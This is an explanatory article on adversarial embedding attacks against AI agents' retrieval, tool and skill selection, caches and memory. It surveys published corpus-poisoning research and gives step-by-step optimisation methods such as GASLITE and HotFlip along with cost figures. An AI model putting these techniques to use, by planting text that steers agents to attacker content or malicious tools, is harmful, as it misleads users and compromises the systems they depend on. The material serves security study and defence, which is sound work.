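# Adversarial embedding attacks on AI agents: retrieval, routing and tool selection

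## Where agents use embeddings, and what an attacker can change

An adversarial embedding attack is an attempt to steer an AI system by planting text that the system's search will rank near the top. The usual targets are AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task, calls tools such as a calendar or a payment service, and acts on the results. Agents usually also draw on documents, notes from earlier sessions, tool descriptions and instruction files. There is usually far more of this text than the model can take in at once, so a less computationally intensive search step first selects a few items. Often that step compares embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to word it so that its vector lies close to the vectors of chosen queries. If that works, the attacker influences which text is selected before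 the language model processes any of it.

### Embeddings and similarity

OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* defines an embedding as a list of floating point numbers. A small distance between two embeddings suggests that their texts are closely related, even if they share no words. In an example from OpenAI, the best match for a question about the moon landing is a sentence that mentions July 1969, with 0% word overlap and 65% embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake has 40% word overlap but only 28% embedding similarity.

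Two measures of similarity matter here. The dot product of two vectors with $d$ numbers each is

$$u \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i v_i$$

and cosine similarity divides it by the lengths of the vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. OpenAI's vectors have length 1 by default, according to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, so ranking them by straight-line distance also gives the same order. Where lengths vary, the dot product favours long vectors.

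A retriever is the component that does the searching. It embeds the query $q$ with an embedding model $E$, compares the result with the vector of every item $x$ in a collection $D$, and returns the top-k, the $k$ highest-scoring items:

$$R_k(q, D) = \text{the } k \text{ items } x \in D \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(E(q), E(x))$$

Two dimensions are enough to show what a planted item does. Let the query be (1, 0), and let the collection hold two benign items, A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8). The attacker adds M = (0.96, 0.28). All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a plain dot product:

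- A: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80
- B: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60
- M: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96

Before the attack, a retriever with k=1 returned A, and one with k=2 returned A and B. After the attack, k=1 returns only M, and k=2 returns M and A, dropping B even though B itself has not changed. To fill both places, the attacker would need a second item that scores above 0.80.

### One request through an agent

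Suppose an employee asks a workplace AI assistant to book a train to a conference and stay within the travel policy. The assistant may then make up to six choices, any of which may rely on embeddings.

The system may first check whether it has already answered a similar question. A semantic cache stores replies with the embeddings of the questions that produced them, and returns a stored reply when a new question's cosine similarity to an old one passes a threshold. GPTCache, one of the caches attacked in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), works this way. The language model doesn't run on a hit, but on a miss a router may choose which language model answers, perhaps a cheap one for easy requests and an expensive one for the rest. *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval* (2026) uses one shared search over published descriptions to choose tools, skills, and agents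 along with their models.

The agent then gathers material from its memory and the company's files. Its memory may hold a note that this employee avoids early departures. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests a memory system that finds such notes by embedding similarity. The travel policy comes from the company's files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever places documents in the model's context, and the model uses them to answer a question. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), Tran, Dang and colleagues write the answer as $y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$, where $F$ is the language model, $q$ the question, $R$ the retriever, $D$ the document collection and $P$ the model's instructions. $D$ appears only inside $R$, so a stored document affects the answer only if the retriever returns it.

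Finally, the agent needs a tool for booking trains and perhaps a skill, a package built around a file of instructions for one type of job. *Tool search with embeddings* (Keetay, 2025), a worked example for Anthropic's Claude models, shows how an agent can search for tools. The code joins each tool's name, description and parameters into one text, embeds that text as 384 numbers, and ranks eight tools against a request to check the weather. The weather tool scores 0.560, the forecast tool 0.508 and an air-quality tool 0.401. A planted tool would rank first here with any score above 0.560, well below the 0.96 in the toy example.

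Developers accept this extra step because it reduces how much text the model has to read. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) measured the savings on a library of 690 skills. Loading the whole catalogue used 46,915 tokens (the word pieces that models read) per task, while searching it used about 560.

Many agents search by other means, though. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes two built-in methods for catalogues of up to 10,000 tools: pattern matching and BM25, a long-established formula that scores shared words. Developers can add embeddings. Other systems combine BM25 or similar word matching with embeddings. Kolluru and Sportsman's default ranker does this, as does the document search in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, which lets developers set the weight of each. An attack tuned only to the embedding may be less effective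 where shared words also affect the ranking.

One request can also trigger many searches. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, model an agent's run as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Some agents skip stages and others repeat them, and repetition may give planted text several chances to be retrieved in one task.

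### Retrieval, then selection

For tools, two components share the decision. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write it as two steps. The retriever first computes the top-k tool documents $D_k$ for the task $q$. The language model then picks one of them:

$$d^* = \mathrm{LLM}(q, D_k), \qquad d^* \in D_k$$

The prompt for the second step contains the names and descriptions of the $k$ candidates and an instruction to choose one. A tool outside $D_k$ does not appear in that prompt, so even a more capable language model cannot choose it unless it searches again.

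This bottleneck causes problems even without an attacker. Kolluru and Sportsman's ranker put the right skill in the top five for 73.5% of 117 realistic queries. For the rest, the agent could not have picked the right skill because it never saw it. An attacker can use the same bottleneck to get an item into the top $k$ or to keep other items out. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) studies the second case, in which planted tools fill all $k$ places, so any tool the agent then calls belongs to the attacker.

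A planted tool that reaches the top-$k$ must still be selected over any benign tools there. Three of the five skill routers tested in *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) add a reranker, a second model that rescores the shortlist before the agent sees it. With documents, the agent's model usually reads all $k$ passages, so a planted passage has to outweigh the content of the others.

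The cut-off rule also changes the attacker's task. Plain top-k search returns $k$ items however poor the match, as *Hidden in Memory* points out for agent memory. In a sparsely filled store, a planted item may be retrieved just because it has little competition. If a cache has a threshold, the planted item has to meet it even when the cache is otherwise empty.

### What the attacker can write

The planted item M had convenient coordinates, but attackers cannot normally set coordinates directly. They submit a web page or a tool description, and the victim's embedding model computes the vector. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) measured how much an attacker could gain without this restriction by scoring the average vector of the target queries as if it were a document. They treat the result only as a simulation, since a real attacker must find words whose embedding is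 close to that vector.

An attacker can't directly control even the tokens that the victim's model receives, because an optimised list of tokens can change when it is written out as text and the model splits it up again. Ben-Tov and Sharif mainly attribute the weak results of an earlier attack to this problem. On some models, that attack did worse than repeating the query.

The attacker therefore has to work through text. A trigger is a string optimised to move the embedding of the text or query that contains it, and the attacker has to search for one that works well. Some embedding models make this search easier, because their vectors cluster in a few directions (anisotropy) or because certain vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others.

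Corpus poisoning means adding crafted texts to the collection a retriever searches, without changing the retriever. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system to do this. Tran and colleagues describe insert-only access as the realistic case, where the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. Who can add documents depends on the store.

- A web author can publish a page or edit a public one. Ben-Tov and Sharif mention Wikipedia, open-source documentation and Reddit comments as sources that retrieval systems draw on.
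- A customer or correspondent can reach private collections. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives product reviews and support tickets as routes into a company's knowledge base. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used a single email.
- A tool or skill publisher writes the very name and description that the search embeds. Jawad and Brunel point to open catalogues such as the GPT Store and the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. Publishing there takes little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap domain, and by default nobody checks identities or caps the number of entries.
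- A user controls the query, which is what caches and model routers embed.
- Someone whose messages or files an agent remembers can write to its memory, with or without an account on the system. Shahriar and colleagues also count messages between cooperating agents as a way in.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs. A no-box attacker can neither inspect nor query the target.

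Attackers can get white-box access to the embedding model in many private systems because these systems run on public models. An attacker who correctly guesses which model a system uses can download an exact copy. Keetay's example and Kolluru and Sportsman's skill library both use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted over 300 million downloads of the public MiniLM-L6 by February 2025.

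At the other extreme, the no-box attacker that Shi and colleagues define cannot see the tool library, the value of $k$, the search results or the users' exact wording, and cannot query the retriever or the language model. The attacker can only build a surrogate (or shadow) model, a stand-in they can use freely, and hope that text that works on the surrogate also works on the target.

Authors do not use these labels consistently. Chang and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although it can obtain vectors from the embedding model's public interface. Tran and colleagues would call that attacker grey-box, a level between white-box and black-box. Jawad and Brunel also describe a black-box setting, but their attacker cannot query the deployed retriever at all, which Shi and colleagues define as no-box. Two success rates reported for "black-box" attacks may therefore involve attackers with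 very different powers.

### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection targets the language model by putting instructions in its context that it then follows against the user's interests. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a document that the agent retrieves. An embedding attack targets the ranking, and the planted text need not contain any instructions; it may just state a falsehood. The planted tools in Jawad and Brunel's experiments did not function and only took up places in the ranking.

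In practice, an injection often fails without an embedding attack because the malicious text is never retrieved. Chang and colleagues tried unoptimised malicious text on 11 standard search collections, and the retriever never returned it for natural queries. Najjar and colleagues found a similar effect with skills. The benign skills ranked first on every task, but after an existing injection method rewrote them, they ranked first on only about 11% of tasks when competing against some 2,000 benign skills. In earlier tests the agent received the poisoned skill directly, and adding the router cut the effective success of such injections by 87–97%. These figures count only skills that rank first. An agent that sees several candidates might pick the second, so the real reduction could be smaller, though it would still be large.

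Many attacks therefore combine the two. Chang and colleagues split the planted text into a trigger fragment, which only raises the text's rank, and an attack fragment, which holds the instructions. Shi and colleagues split a tool's description the same way, with one part aimed at the retriever and the other at the model that selects the tool.

### Measuring success

Researchers measure what the retriever returns, what the agent does, or both. The toy example can show the difference if we add a second query, (0, 1). M scores 0.28 on this query, behind B at 0.80 and A at 0.60, so it misses the top two.

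| Metric | What it reports | Toy example, two queries, k=2 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared@k | Share of queries for which at least one planted item is in the top-k | 50% |
| Hit@1 | Share of tasks for which the planted item ranks first | 50% |
| Top-k domination rate (TDR) | Share of queries for which every item in the top-k belongs to the attacker | 0% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the final goal | Depends on what the agent does |

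Other papers use different names for these quantities. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports appeared@k as an "any-poison retrieval rate" and counts a hit even when the document was written for a different target query. It also reports the attacker's average share of the top-k, which would be 25% in the toy example. This share is easy to confuse with TDR, but an attacker who holds half of every list has an average share of 50% and a TDR of zero.

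ASR needs the most care when comparing studies, because each defines success differently. *ToxicRAG* counts an attack as successful if a judge model finds that the answer adopts the attacker's claim and did not do so before the poisoning. Jawad and Brunel count a success whenever the agent selects any planted tool. Najjar and colleagues require the planted skill to rank first and its harmful script to run, so an ASR of 50% is much harder to reach on their measure than on Jawad and Brunel's.

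Jawad and Brunel also derive that ASR can never fall below TDR, since an agent that sees only the attacker's tools cannot choose a benign one. The bound holds only if the agent calls a tool. If the agent is shown $k$ useless tools and calls none of them, it has still lost access to the benign ones, but this outcome does not count towards ASR.

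## How adversarial text is optimised to match chosen queries

To plant a text that ranks highly for chosen queries, an attacker has to pick a target vector and then find words whose embedding lands near it. Most attacks use the average of the queries' vectors as the target, which is easy to compute. Finding the words takes nearly all of the computing time, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they search for them.

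### Aiming at the centroid

Corpus poisoning in its current form goes back to *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023). Earlier attacks had promoted a passage for one query or a handful. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that would rank highly for a broad set of queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. They took a sample of queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and searched for the passage $a$ with the highest mean similarity to them:

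$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i) \cdot E(a)$$

The dot product is linear, so $E(a)$ can move outside the sum:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i) \cdot E(a) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i) \right) \cdot E(a) = c \cdot E(a)$$

Here $c$ is the centroid, the average of the query vectors. An attacker with 10,000 sample queries can compute $c$ once and compare each draft with a single vector. The same holds for cosine similarity if the vectors are first scaled to length 1.

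Take the queries (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1. Their centroid is (0.8, 0.4), with length 0.894, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447). The cosines are:

- with (1, 0): 1 × 0.894 + 0 × 0.447 = 0.894
- with (0.6, 0.8): 0.6 × 0.894 + 0.8 × 0.447 = 0.894

For either query, a passage at this point outranks a benign item that scores 0.85 and loses to one that scores 0.95.

The value 0.894 appears twice because, when the vectors have length 1, the highest mean cosine that any single passage can reach equals the length of the centroid. Queries that lie further apart have a shorter centroid. The centroid of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.707, and a passage aimed in that direction would score lower than both benign items. One passage can therefore match a group of similar queries far better than a mixed group.

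The attacker wants the planted passage to appear in the top-$k$ for as many queries as possible, which a high average similarity doesn't guarantee. Ben-Tov and Sharif start from this goal. For each query, the passage must score higher than the item currently in $k$-th place. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know these thresholds, so Ben-Tov and Sharif maximise total similarity instead, and the solution is again the centroid.

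This shortcut can pick the wrong text. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 for (1, 0) but only 0.55 for (0.6, 0.8). A passage at the centroid beats only the lower threshold. A passage at (1, 0) scores 1 and 0.6 and beats both, although its mean is only 0.8. Still, the average seems to be a good guide in practice. During Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks, appeared@10 on unseen queries rose along with similarity to the centroid.

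### Why text is hard to optimise

Attackers have to change the text, so they can't nudge vectors towards the centroid in small steps as they could if they edited the vectors directly. Each token is either replaced or left alone, and the points between two tokens' vectors usually don't correspond to any token.

An attacker cannot test every possible passage. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) count about $10^{135}$ possible passages of 30 tokens for a vocabulary of 32,500. Even testing every one-token change to one such passage would take 30 × 32,500 = 975,000 runs of the embedding model.

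Most white-box attacks get around this with HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each input vector. Applied to retrieval, HotFlip treats that response as a straight line and estimates what would happen if token $t'$ replaced token $t_i$:

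$$\Delta \, \mathrm{sim} \approx (e_{t'} - e_{t_i}) \cdot g_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the model's input vector for token $t$, and $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$. Suppose $g_i$ is (0.5, −0.2) and the current token's vector is (0.1, 0.3). Replacing that token with one whose vector is (0.8, 0.1) gives an estimated change of 0.7 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.39. A token with vector (0.2, 0.9) gives −0.07. A single matrix multiplication produces this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

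The gradient's estimates are rough because a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Su and colleagues found that the gradient's first choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, though the best swap was among its top ten 58% of the time. Attacks therefore use the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then run the embedding model on each resulting text and keep the one that scores best.

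Corpus poisoning is in one respect easier than the task HotFlip was built for, because someone planting a new passage has no original meaning to keep. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words in film reviews while keeping the meaning, they could fool the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

### The first attacks

Zhong and colleagues start from a random passage of 50 tokens. At each of 5,000 steps, their program picks a random position, uses HotFlip to shortlist replacement tokens and makes the best swap. To create several passages, they group the queries with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and generate one passage for each group.

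In tests on Natural Questions, a set of questions with 2.6 million Wikipedia passages, a single planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of questions when the embedding model was Contriever. The rate was 0.0% for DPR, an older model trained on those questions. With 50 planted passages, the rate rose to 99.4% for Contriever and 18.8% for DPR. With 500, which is less than 0.02% of the collection, every model tested returned a planted passage for at least half of the questions.

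The passages also worked on collections they had not been written for. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions appeared in the results for 94.1% of the questions in a financial dataset. That test used Contriever, which has since proved unusually easy to attack, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the earlier work and mostly confirmed it. The original code computed a gradient for each pair of query and passage. Li and colleagues replaced the queries in each batch with their centroid. This change and batch processing together cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The attack stayed about as strong, and with 50 passages on Natural Questions it improved from 34.5% to 43.4% against the model ANCE.

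The results didn't match for one model, Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever with extra training on search queries. Rerunning the original code gave much higher success rates than Zhong and colleagues had reported. On Natural Questions, appeared@20 was 48.4% instead of the reported 0.5% with one passage, and 96.0% instead of 80.9% with 50. On a second dataset, it was 95.3% instead of 34.9% with 50 passages. Li and colleagues suspect the 0.5% is a typo but had received no reply when they published. A single typo wouldn't explain the other gaps. If the new results are right, the model is much more vulnerable than the original paper reported.

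They also tried the attack without any queries, aiming at centroids of the stored passages instead. Planting passages equal to 0.01% of a collection was enough for an appeared@20 above 80% against both versions of Contriever. The two collections were small, so 0.01% meant about one passage in one and six in the other. DPR and the newer Dragon+ were barely affected.

HotFlip, as Zhong and colleagues used it, tests its whole shortlist of candidate tokens at one random position. If none helps, it may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. Su and colleagues improved the search with approximate greedy gradient descent, which spreads the shortlist over all positions, for example by testing the five most promising tokens at each of 30 positions instead of 150 at one. If none of these helps, it tests the next five at each position.

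With one planted passage on Natural Questions, this raised appeared@20 against ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%. Against Contriever the gain was about one point, and against DPR both methods stayed near 2%. These numbers aren't comparable with the 1.0% that Zhong and colleagues reached against ANCE with one passage, because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages, where a planted passage has far less competition than among 2.6 million. Their control, which chose candidate tokens at random, still reached 80.2% against Contriever, so success on that model is weak evidence that an attack is well designed.

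### GASLITE step by step

GASLITE is Ben-Tov and Sharif's own attack. Each planted passage begins with the message the attacker wants to spread, which stays fixed, followed by a trigger of 100 tokens. The program computes the centroid of the sample queries, fills the trigger with ordinary text, and then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Make 50 copies of the trigger, each with one random token changed, and average their gradients at every position.
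2. Pick 20 positions at random.
3. At the first of these positions, use the averaged gradient to shortlist 128 replacement tokens.
4. Turn each resulting token list into text and back into tokens, and discard it if the tokens have changed.
5. Run the embedding model on the remaining candidates and keep the best one, or the current token if nothing beats it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at the other positions, each time starting from the updated trigger.

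The averaging in step 1 makes the estimates less dependent on one exact wording, which is useful because the swaps will change that wording. Making up to 20 swaps per round saves time because they all reuse the same gradients. Step 4 removes token lists that would change if they were written out as text and tokenised again. For example, an optimiser might choose the separate tokens "car" and "pet", but the victim's model may process "carpet" as one token.

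Ben-Tov and Sharif removed these features one at a time in a small test with one passage, one embedding model (E5) and queries about Harry Potter. They scored each version on the same queries it had been optimised for, so the numbers are higher than they would be on new queries:

| Version | Cosine with the centroid | Appeared@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
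| No check that tokens survive | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| No averaging of gradients | 0.966 | 71.2% |
| Separate queries instead of the centroid, no averaging | 0.822 | 7.2% |

A drop of less than 0.01 in cosine similarity lowered visibility by 13 percentage points, because many benign passages have nearly the same score. Summing over separate queries is mathematically the same objective as using the centroid, so the collapse in the last row comes mostly from slower computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their code is tuned for the centroid, which may exaggerate the difference.

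To produce several passages, GASLITE divides the queries into groups with k-means and runs once per group. In the toy example, an attacker with two passages could match one to each query and so beat the benign item at 0.95 as well. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. K-means did best overall among the approximations tested. A greedy alternative was slightly better on some models when the attacker had few passages, but it required read access to the collection.

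Optimising each passage took up to about an hour on one graphics card. Ten passages would take up to about ten hours, which is slow, but a motivated individual could easily do it.

### What the attacker has to know

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine embedding models using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They varied how much the attacker knew about the queries.

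When the attacker knew the exact query, one GASLITE passage per query ranked first for all 50 queries tested, on all nine models. The malicious message alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query after the message put 31–96% of the passages in the top ten, depending on the model, so an attacker who knows the exact wording may not need an optimiser.

An attacker usually knows the topic of a query but not its exact wording. To simulate this, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight concepts, such as vaccines and mortgages, and collected the queries that mention each one. They used half of each set for the attack and tested it on the other half. In the hardest setting, the attack used 25,000 queries on all sorts of subjects and was tested on about 7,000 new ones. The table gives appeared@10 on the test queries.

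| Embedding model | Known concept, 1 passage | Known concept, 10 passages | Arbitrary queries, 100 passages | Arbitrary queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
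| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Ten adversarial passages make up about one in 880,000 of the passages here, yet on six of the nine models they reached the top ten results for more than half of the new queries on a known concept. With the same number of passages, Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 16%, and passages stuffed with sample queries averaged 1%.

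The attack benefited from test queries that closely resembled those used to optimise the text. On the least similar 30%, appeared@10 against E5 fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for iPhones. The attacker may not need real queries, since about 250 queries written by a language model sometimes worked as well.

The last column gives the scores for the centroids themselves, used in place of text. For Arctic, this would raise appeared@10 from 18.6% to 81.1%, so a better way of finding text could make attacks on arbitrary queries much stronger. For MiniLM, even the centroids reach only 1.3%, so an attacker would need many more passages or a better way to place them. Other vectors might do better than centroids, so these scores are not a strict upper limit.

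In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif advertised an invented phone brand against competitors. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to the collection, including direct answers to shoppers' likely questions. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten. With optimised triggers, they reached it for 76.2% of new phone queries, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone, of which the collection contains thousands. The iPhone passages still appeared in the top ten for 75.0% of the queries, down from 77.5%. The attack also worked in a test on a chat application that searches uploaded files.

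### Transfer from a surrogate

All of these attacks need the target model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can fall back on a surrogate.

Text optimised with HotFlip on a surrogate model mostly fails against the target model. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between closely related models and no successes between different families. Li and colleagues tested seven models against each other, and most success rates were 0.0%. They suspect that the method relies too heavily on the surrogate's own gradients and token vectors. GASLITE's passages transferred mainly within model families, for example between E5 and Arctic, which is based on E5.

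*SentAttack* (2026), which works with whole sentences, argues that transfer should succeed when the surrogate's vectors are close enough to the target's. If all vectors have length 1 and the two models' vectors for any text are within a distance $\delta$ of each other, then the cosine between any two texts differs by at most $2\delta$ between the models. In the toy example, the planted text scores 0.894 and the benign item 0.85. At worst, the target model lowers the planted text's score by $2\delta$ and raises the benign item's by $2\delta$, which narrows the gap by $4\delta$. The planted text is therefore sure to stay ahead if $4\delta$ is less than the gap of 0.044, which holds when $\delta$ is below 0.011.

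That condition is very strict, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates, and some don't even produce vectors of the same size. Transfer can succeed without it because the two models only need to rank the relevant texts similarly. The argument fits transfer within a model family better than transfer between unrelated models.

Newer attacks transfer much better. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that its passages reached the top ten for 64.7% of queries on average across five retrievers they had not been optimised for. The attacker achieved their final goal in 34–44% of cases, as judged by a language model. The retrieval rate was highest against DPR, at 72.8%, which the paper attributes to DPR's similarity to Contriever, the surrogate model used to optimise the passages. But similar architecture can't be the whole explanation, because HotFlip passages optimised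 on Contriever had almost no effect on DPR in Li and colleagues' tests.

The kind of text probably matters more for transfer between models. *SilentRetrieval* tries to preserve a passage's meaning, while HotFlip produces strings of unrelated words that exploit quirks of one model. A passage about the query should score fairly well on any competent embedding model. If so, some of the transfer these studies measure is ordinary relevance, which an attacker could get by pasting the query into the passage.

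Other ways of improving transfer point in the same direction:

- *Confundo* (2026) uses three surrogates at once. With one surrogate, its attacks worked mainly on systems using that same model. With all three, they also worked on retrievers outside the set.
- *Someone Hid It* (2026) compares texts by the surrogate's input vectors for individual tokens, not by its final embedding. This transferred better to retrievers based on large language models. The paper suggests that changes optimised in the last layer lose their effect when translated back into words.
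- *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) starts from a target document, with no knowledge of the queries, and optimises in the embedding space before producing text. It reports results similar to earlier attacks in the white-box setting and better ones in the black-box setting.

### Searching on returned scores

If the attacker can get embeddings from the target model, even without its weights, trial and error can replace the gradient. Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, an older technique for simulating rare events. Their attack places a short trigger in front of the malicious text and keeps a table with the probability of every token at each position. At the start, all tokens are equally likely. In each round, the program

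1. draws a batch of triggers from the table,
2. gets the embedding of each trigger with the malicious text attached, and computes its cosine with the target query,
3. keeps the best-scoring fraction, and
4. shifts the table towards the tokens in those triggers.

Suppose a token has probability 0.02 at some position and appears there in 30% of the best triggers. If the program weights the old probability and the new frequency equally, the token's probability rises to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16. After enough rounds, most sampled triggers contain tokens that work well.

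The table treats positions as independent, which keeps it small but leaves out which tokens work well together. Even so, triggers of as few as ten tokens achieved near-100% retrieval on 11 search collections and eight embedding models, including commercial ones. Attacking OpenAI's models cost as little as $0.21 per target query. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers little protection against attacks on a known query if anyone can buy embeddings from the model.

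Each of those triggers targets one query. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm for the harder task of covering many queries at once. The algorithm keeps a population of passages, scores each by its cosine similarity to the centroid, combines parts of the higher-scoring ones and randomly changes some tokens.

Two properties of embedding models speed this up. Shuffling a sentence's words hardly changes its embedding, so the algorithm can focus on which words to include and mostly ignore their order. Some words also affect the embedding far more than others. Deleting "animal" from "Which animal is the fastest?" changes it much more than deleting "the". The algorithm therefore favours rare, informative words at the start and is less likely to replace them later.

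Wang and colleagues compared it with HotFlip and with Vec2Text, a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. An attacker can apply Vec2Text to the centroid. The researchers used each method to plant 50 passages against the model GTR-base. The table shows appeared@20.

| Collection | HotFlip (white-box) | Vec2Text | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
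| NFCorpus (medicine) | 71.2% | 38.7% | 44.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 25.2% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| SciDocs (science) | 14.3% | 26.5% | 20.3% |

HotFlip was stronger on three of the four collections but took 6.5 to 9.3 times as long as the genetic algorithm. Wang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats Vec2Text, but it didn't on SciDocs. SciDocs had no separate training queries, so they tested the attacks on the same queries they had optimised them for. All these rates are far below those of Chang and colleagues, mainly because a passage that must match many queries can't be close to each of them.

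### Text written by a language model

An attacker can also ask a language model to write text relevant to the chosen queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a simple version of this with E5. For each group of queries, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise the passages that currently ranked first, then added the summary to the malicious message. An attack with ten such passages reached the top ten for 18% of new Harry Potter queries and 2% of new mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. Relevant prose helps a little, but it competes with benign passages that are just as relevant.

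*Confundo* fine-tunes a language model to write the poisoned texts, using its three surrogates during training. Its texts had near-perfect retrieval rates on every retriever tested, including the word-matching formula BM25, on which the passages of Zhong and colleagues had a success rate of 0%. Word matching therefore offers little protection against a planted text that uses the same words as the query.

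## Why some embedding models are easier to attack

The same attack gives very different results on different embedding models. One GASLITE passage aimed at a known concept reached the top ten for 99.9% of new queries on Contriever, but only 5.0% on aMPNet. Ben-Tov and Sharif link such gaps to how a model scores similarity, how its vectors spread out, and how varied the targeted queries are. They present these links as correlations, though a few experiments, including some of their own, come closer to testing causes.

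### Long vectors

Dot-product scores depend on length as well as direction, so an attacker can gain by making the planted passage's vector longer.

In this example, the two queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the benign items are A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8). The attacker plants a passage whose embedding points halfway between the queries. The table gives the dot products.

| Item | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) |
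|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Planted passage, length 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Planted passage, length 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At length 1, the planted passage ranks second for both queries. At length 2 it ranks first for both, and any length above 1.13 would be enough. Under cosine similarity, it would score 0.71 at any length. Extra length raises the dot product only for queries less than 90 degrees from the passage. For the query (−1, 0), doubling the length from 1 to 2 lowers the score from −0.71 to −1.41.

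Real attacks exploit this. One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's test queries asks for the name of a film cowboy's horse. On Contriever-MS, which uses the dot product, the planted passage scored 4.29, while the best genuine answer scored 1.97 and the query scored 2.36 against itself. On E5, which uses cosine similarity, scores can't exceed 1, and the planted passage outscored the best genuine answer by a smaller margin, 0.98 to 0.91.

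Ben-Tov and Sharif also changed the attack to penalise long vectors, and removed any planted passage whose vector was longer than the longest benign one. With ten planted passages per concept, the attack then reached the top ten results on Contriever-MS for 9.6% of queries, down from 99.9%. This is close to a causal test of vector length, because the model and the queries stayed the same. It probably overstates the effect, since the penalty also makes it harder for the attack to find text that works.

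Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulation with ideal vectors also suggests that vector length affects how easy a model is to attack. For dot-product models, they set each vector's length to the 99th percentile of real passages, which is long but not abnormal. On Contriever-MS, the real attack outperformed the simulation when the attacker knew the concept, even though it had to find actual text. They attribute this to the abnormally long vectors that the attack can produce. Training may matter too. Contriever is even easier to attack than Contriever-MS, and it is the only one of the nine models not trained on these search queries.

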